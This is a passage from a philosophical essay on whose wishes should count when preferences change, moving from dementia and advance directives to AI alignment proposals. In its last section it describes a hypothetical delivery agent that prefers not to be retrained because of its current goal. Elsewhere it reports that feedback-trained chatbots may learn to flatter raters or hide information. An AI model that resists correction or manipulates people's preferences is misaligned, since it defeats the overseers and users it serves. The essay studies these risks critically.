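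Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that we should give more weight to the patient in front of us. People who sign such documents may know little about dementia and fail to foresee that they could be content living with it. Many people also don't think of their lives as a single story with a right ending. Dresser would therefore treat Margo's pneumonia if her life still seemed good to her. Dworkin could accept that Margo is content and answer that her earlier self may have foreseen this and still objected to living that way.

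In 1999, Agnieszka Jaworska questioned an assumption that Dworkin needs by arguing that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. On her account, a person who values something doesn't only desire it but also thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it. Michael Smith made a similar distinction between caring about justice and disliking constant grinning. A patient who still wants to help others, and would be ashamed not to, has values that count now, whatever she wrote ten years ago. This seems right for people in the earlier stages of the disease. It doesn't settle Dworkin and Dresser's disagreement about someone who enjoys her lunch but no longer values anything in Jaworska's sense.

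Belgian law on euthanasia comes close to requiring both selves to approve. Demuynck (2026), in *Hoe bepaal je of iemand wilsbekwaam is?*, reports that a patient must be mentally competent both when she requests euthanasia and when a doctor performs it. The neurologist Patrick Cras told Demuynck that there are few objective criteria for competence. The requirement protects a contented patient from a decision she no longer remembers making. But a woman who wants to die only once her dementia is severe can't arrange it in advance. She must either die earlier than she wanted, while she is still competent, or give up euthanasia.

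## Formal models and proposals for artificial agents

The designer of a machine that acts for people has to decide in advance which of their wishes it should follow, whereas a doctor can see the patient before deciding whether to follow an old directive. The machine may also change what people wish for. Some AI researchers have responded with versions of the ideal observer and the informed self, and others have modeled the disagreement between earlier and later selves mathematically.

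### Extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a machine far more intelligent than any person. It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. He calls working this out "extrapolation".

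The machine would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The estimate would include how people would influence one another as they learned. The machine would then act on the wishes that humankind would share. It would weigh how strong a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent.

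Railton's informed self would correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. The clause about the people we wish we were is closer to Lewis's view. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That future Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The machine has a reason to consult the changed Fred because Fred himself wants to change. If he were content with his hatred, the machine would need some other reason.

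Yudkowsky also considers how far an extrapolated wish is from the person as she is now. The distance is short if she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He suggests that distant selves should have more power to forbid than to command. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Shemmer's rule is stricter, since it disregards an informed self's advice unless someone whom the actual person reasonably trusts could understand the justification.

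Some extrapolations would have no single result. Ana's concern for security ended at 35 points or 50, depending on whether she imagined ruin or calm first. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". When there is too much of it, he wants an early version of the machine to call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This precaution is sensible, but Ana would still have to decide about her treatment.

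### A procedure for finding out

Railton's theory is an account of what a person's good consists in, while extrapolated volition is a procedure for finding out what to do. Yudkowsky treats the procedure as a starting point that could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favored something else. An approximate answer may therefore be good enough.

This helps with some of Sobel's objections to fully informed judges. If Ana's informed selves at different times would disagree, a definition of her good needs the correct way to combine their verdicts, but a machine needs only a reasonable one. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, mentions a parliamentary model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for uncertainty between ethical theories. Each theory's delegates have limited influence and can use more of it on the decisions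 that matter most to them. A machine could fill such a parliament with versions of Ana, extrapolated from different dates and along different paths, who would vote and trade with each other. No single judge would have to live every life and forget each one before the next, so the problems with amnesia would not arise.

Sobel's worry still applies, because every superior Ana in the parliament could think ordinary life not worth living. No member would have lived every life, so each might misjudge the lives she hadn't lived. Someone would also have to choose the members, and if most of the possible paths drove Ana mad, a random selection would give mad Anas a majority. Models detailed enough to vote like Ana might be people themselves, and it might be wrong to switch them off afterwards.

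A parliament also needs a rule for what happens if its members can't agree. Arbital reports Thomas Cederborg's objection to one such rule, which makes a randomly chosen member dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of the members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If the others score a good outcome at 1, no outcome at 0 and the hell at −100, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them. Since this is worse than no outcome, they would give up everything they could have gained to avoid the random choice, and the 1 per cent would get whatever they demanded.

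Yudkowsky also has a theory of what "right" means, which Arbital keeps separate from the proposal for a machine. On this theory, someone who asks what is right is asking what an idealised version of herself would want if it knew all the facts and arguments and had perfect self-knowledge and self-control. Her extrapolated volition determines what the question is about, but for a particular speaker at a particular time, the answer doesn't vary with the state of her brain. This resembles a rigidified theory that fixes both a world and a time.

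The entry asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had built such a machine, since they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Asking it to follow whatever people would believe in a thousand years would not have worked, because the machine would influence those beliefs, and people left to themselves might by then have accidentally altered their brains to be permanently blissful. The entry instead counts a change as progress if it would come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. Ana's treatment doesn't work in any of these ways.

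According to Arbital, designers should try this goal only once they are extremely confident that they can give a machine a complicated goal, and not on the first advanced machine they build.

### When the machine can change the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study machines that serve people whose preferences change. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, the action affects the state of the world, and a fixed reward function gives each step a score. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their "dynamic reward" version has five parts:

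- a set of possible states of the world
- a set of possible cognitive states of the person, covering anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions for the machine
- a rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action
- a reward function for each cognitive state

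In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it later does nothing, he returns to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing the conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and showing the theories at 100. In either state, he applies his current scores to every step, including steps at which he would be in the other state.

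Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. The table compares two policies by the reward function Bob has at the start, the one he has at each moment, and the one he has at the end.

| Reward function used | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Moment by moment | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |

The moment-by-moment total for the conspiracy theories is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because Bob objects only the first time. The system should leave him alone according to the initial reward function, but convert him according to the final reward function or the moment-by-moment total. If there were only two steps, the moment-by-moment totals would be 20 for doing nothing and 0 for converting him, so this measure favours conversion only when there are enough later steps to outweigh his first objection. The final reward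 function favours converting him even if the system acts only once, by 100 to 10.

These rules correspond roughly to methods already in use. Carroll and colleagues compare the moment-by-moment rule to recommender systems that maximise clicks over time, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. They compare the final rule to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot trained this way may learn to flatter its raters or hide information from them, because the answer has already influenced them by the time they judge it.

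The moment-by-moment total also adds the scores of two Bobs who disagree. If natural Bob had scored his conversion at −1,000, the system would have left him unchanged. But each Bob could exaggerate his scores to outweigh the other's, and the model provides no way to tell whether either is sincere. Ana's scores before and after treatment raised the same difficulty.

### Why each rule fails somewhere

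Using the initial reward function protects natural Bob, but it would equally protect a Bob who began as a conspiracy theorist. The system would keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he recovered by chance, would convert him again regardless of what he then wanted.

Following a person's initial values can lead a machine to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet. Under his initial reward function, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, even though each further step would score −10 under his new values. Derek approves of this beforehand and already accepts that he may be unhappy, so warning him about it might not change his mind.

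The researchers propose a more cautious criterion, "unambiguous desirability". A policy meets it if, under every reward function the person could come to have, it has at least as high an expected total reward as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine chooses a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other passing policy does better under one of these reward functions without doing worse under another.

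An exercise programme would pass if both the tired and the energetic version of a person welcomed it. In Bob's case, natural Bob rejects any policy that includes conspiracy theories, so only doing nothing passes. The conspiracy theorist scores three steps of doing nothing at −300, but his objection has no effect because the criterion compares every policy with doing nothing. This gives the status quo the same advantage as when we required both selves to approve.

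Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria. One evaluates each step by the reward function the person would have had at that time without the machine. This criterion doesn't help Derek, who would have remained an ambitious non-poet and so would still recommend poetry. Another forbids any policy that changes how the person's reward function develops, and in most of their examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing. A third uses a single privileged judge, such as a person with corrected biases or her extrapolated volition. The designer then has to choose the right judge, and the researchers doubt that anyone could put a real person into Firth's ideal conditions to get the verdict.

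Each of the eight criteria fails in at least one example, either by permitting influence that seems objectionable or by allowing hardly any action. This doesn't prove that every possible criterion must fail, but the researchers also give a more general argument. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An artificial trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would make her energetic, or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores being left alone at 10 and the nudge at −100, while energetic Diana scores being left alone at −100 and the nudge at 100. These scores are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If they are right, no formula that uses only the structure of the model can give the correct answer in both cases.

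The model seems to leave out the difference that matters, for example that Bob's new beliefs are false and Diana's exercise is good for her. Someone would have to add this information, and in doing so would be judging which changes are improvements. The model also omits attitudes to the change itself. Bob's reward functions score what the system does and the resulting states of the world, but not becoming a different sort of person. In the model, he can object to seeing conspiracy theories but not separately to becoming someone who likes them. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest that a richer model could let people evaluate transitions between reward functions. Ana would need such a model to express approval of calm and disapproval of the pill.

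### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that unambiguous desirability would recommend doing nothing too often. In their view, a machine that interacts with people for long enough will inevitably influence what they want, so designers should set limits on how it does so. Their machine would try to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

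- *Inner coherence.* It must not cause too much conflict between her immediate wants, goals, longer commitments and values.
- *Reflective endorsement.* Judged by her preferences at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity.* It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate where they affect her preferences.
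- *Empowerment.* When her preferences are uncertain or unstable, it should favour keeping her options open.

Bob's conversion passes the endorsement test, since he is delighted at the end. The constraint on factual beliefs has an advantage over relying on final preferences alone, because it excludes the conversion if the conspiracy theories are false.

The proposal gives less guidance on Ana's case. Suppose an assistant gave her the mild treatment secretly. Her motives would conflict less, she would be glad at the end, and none of her relevant beliefs would have to become less accurate. The main safeguard would be the limit on influence, which applies to the distance between her actual and baseline preferences, added up over time. If we measure that distance by her weight on security, a fall from 7 to 2 adds 5 points a month, or 60 over a year. A lasting change of one point would also reach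 60 after five years, so the total depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is. Kanwal and Tran leave the measure of distance, the baseline and the limits for others to choose.

A limit on how much a person's preferences may change applies equally to a man who loses his contempt for foreigners and one who acquires it. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. The designer may then need to intervene, but first has to decide which preferences are harmful, and the limit doesn't help with that.

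Tan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) why better information doesn't solve the problem either. If someone's preferences change because she learned something, a machine can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But values can also change through drift, a deliberate decision or a transformative experience. The new preferences are then no more informed than the old ones, so the machine can't choose between them by working out which she would keep if fully informed. Ana's treatment seems to cause this kind of change.

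They also think it is far from clear how engineers could build an ideal observer or extrapolated volition. They suggest that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow agreed standards for good assistance. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person values and helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values grow through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate them. In Ana's case, the assistant would explain the treatment and leave the decision to her. This standard is more practical than a perfect judge, and people already apply something like it to nurses and teachers. It still depends on a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and Tan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate that view.

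### An agent that would refuse to be changed

Engineers may also want to change the machine itself. Suppose an artificial agent plans a company's deliveries and ranks possible futures only by how many parcels arrive on time. Its engineers discover that the drivers are exhausted and want to retrain it to give weight to the drivers' rest. The agent predicts 100 on-time deliveries a day if it keeps its present goal and 90 if they retrain it. Because it ranks both futures by its present goal, it prefers not to be retrained.

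In general, an agent that keeps its goal will later choose the actions it expects to serve that goal best. If it acquires a different goal, it will choose actions to serve that one instead, and these will usually serve its present goal worse and can hardly serve it better. Yudkowsky made this point briefly in 2004, when he wrote that a self-modifying machine with a constant goal of this kind "won't let anyone tamper with its utility function". Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom later gave the argument its best-known forms. There are exceptions. For example, the delivery agent would accept retraining if its engineers would otherwise switch it off, because it would then make 90 punctual deliveries instead of none.

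Parfit's young Russian reasoned in much the same way, but his precautions would have helped the peasants, whereas the delivery agent's refusal leaves the drivers exhausted. Giving the agent full information wouldn't help, because it could know everything about their exhaustion and still give their rest no weight. Requiring either prior approval or informed prior approval would therefore protect the goal that endangers the drivers. An impartial observer could approve of the retraining despite the agent's objection, and the agent's engineers would have good reason to go ahead.

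The argument depends on how the agent ranks futures. Tan and colleagues point out that results about machines avoiding shutdown concern agents that maximise the expected value of a single score, and that engineers can build other kinds of agent. Many existing programs don't represent themselves and so have no preference about whether anyone alters them.

For more general assistants, Tan and colleagues adapt an idea from Elliott Thornley. An agent could rank the ways of carrying out its present instructions, and rank the ways of carrying out new ones, without preferring either set of instructions to the other. It would then have no reason to prevent or cause a change of instructions. Adding up its scores under different instructions wouldn't work, because the agent could raise the total by persuading its user to give easier instructions. Tan and colleagues say it is still unclear how to build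 agents at scale that have no preference between sets of instructions.

An agent like this would regard its goals somewhat as Michael Smith regards his distaste for constant grinning. It would neither refuse modification nor approve of it. Engineers might instead train an agent to approve in advance of any correction they made. Because the engineers would have produced this approval, it would be no better evidence that a correction was good than Ana's gladness after her treatment.
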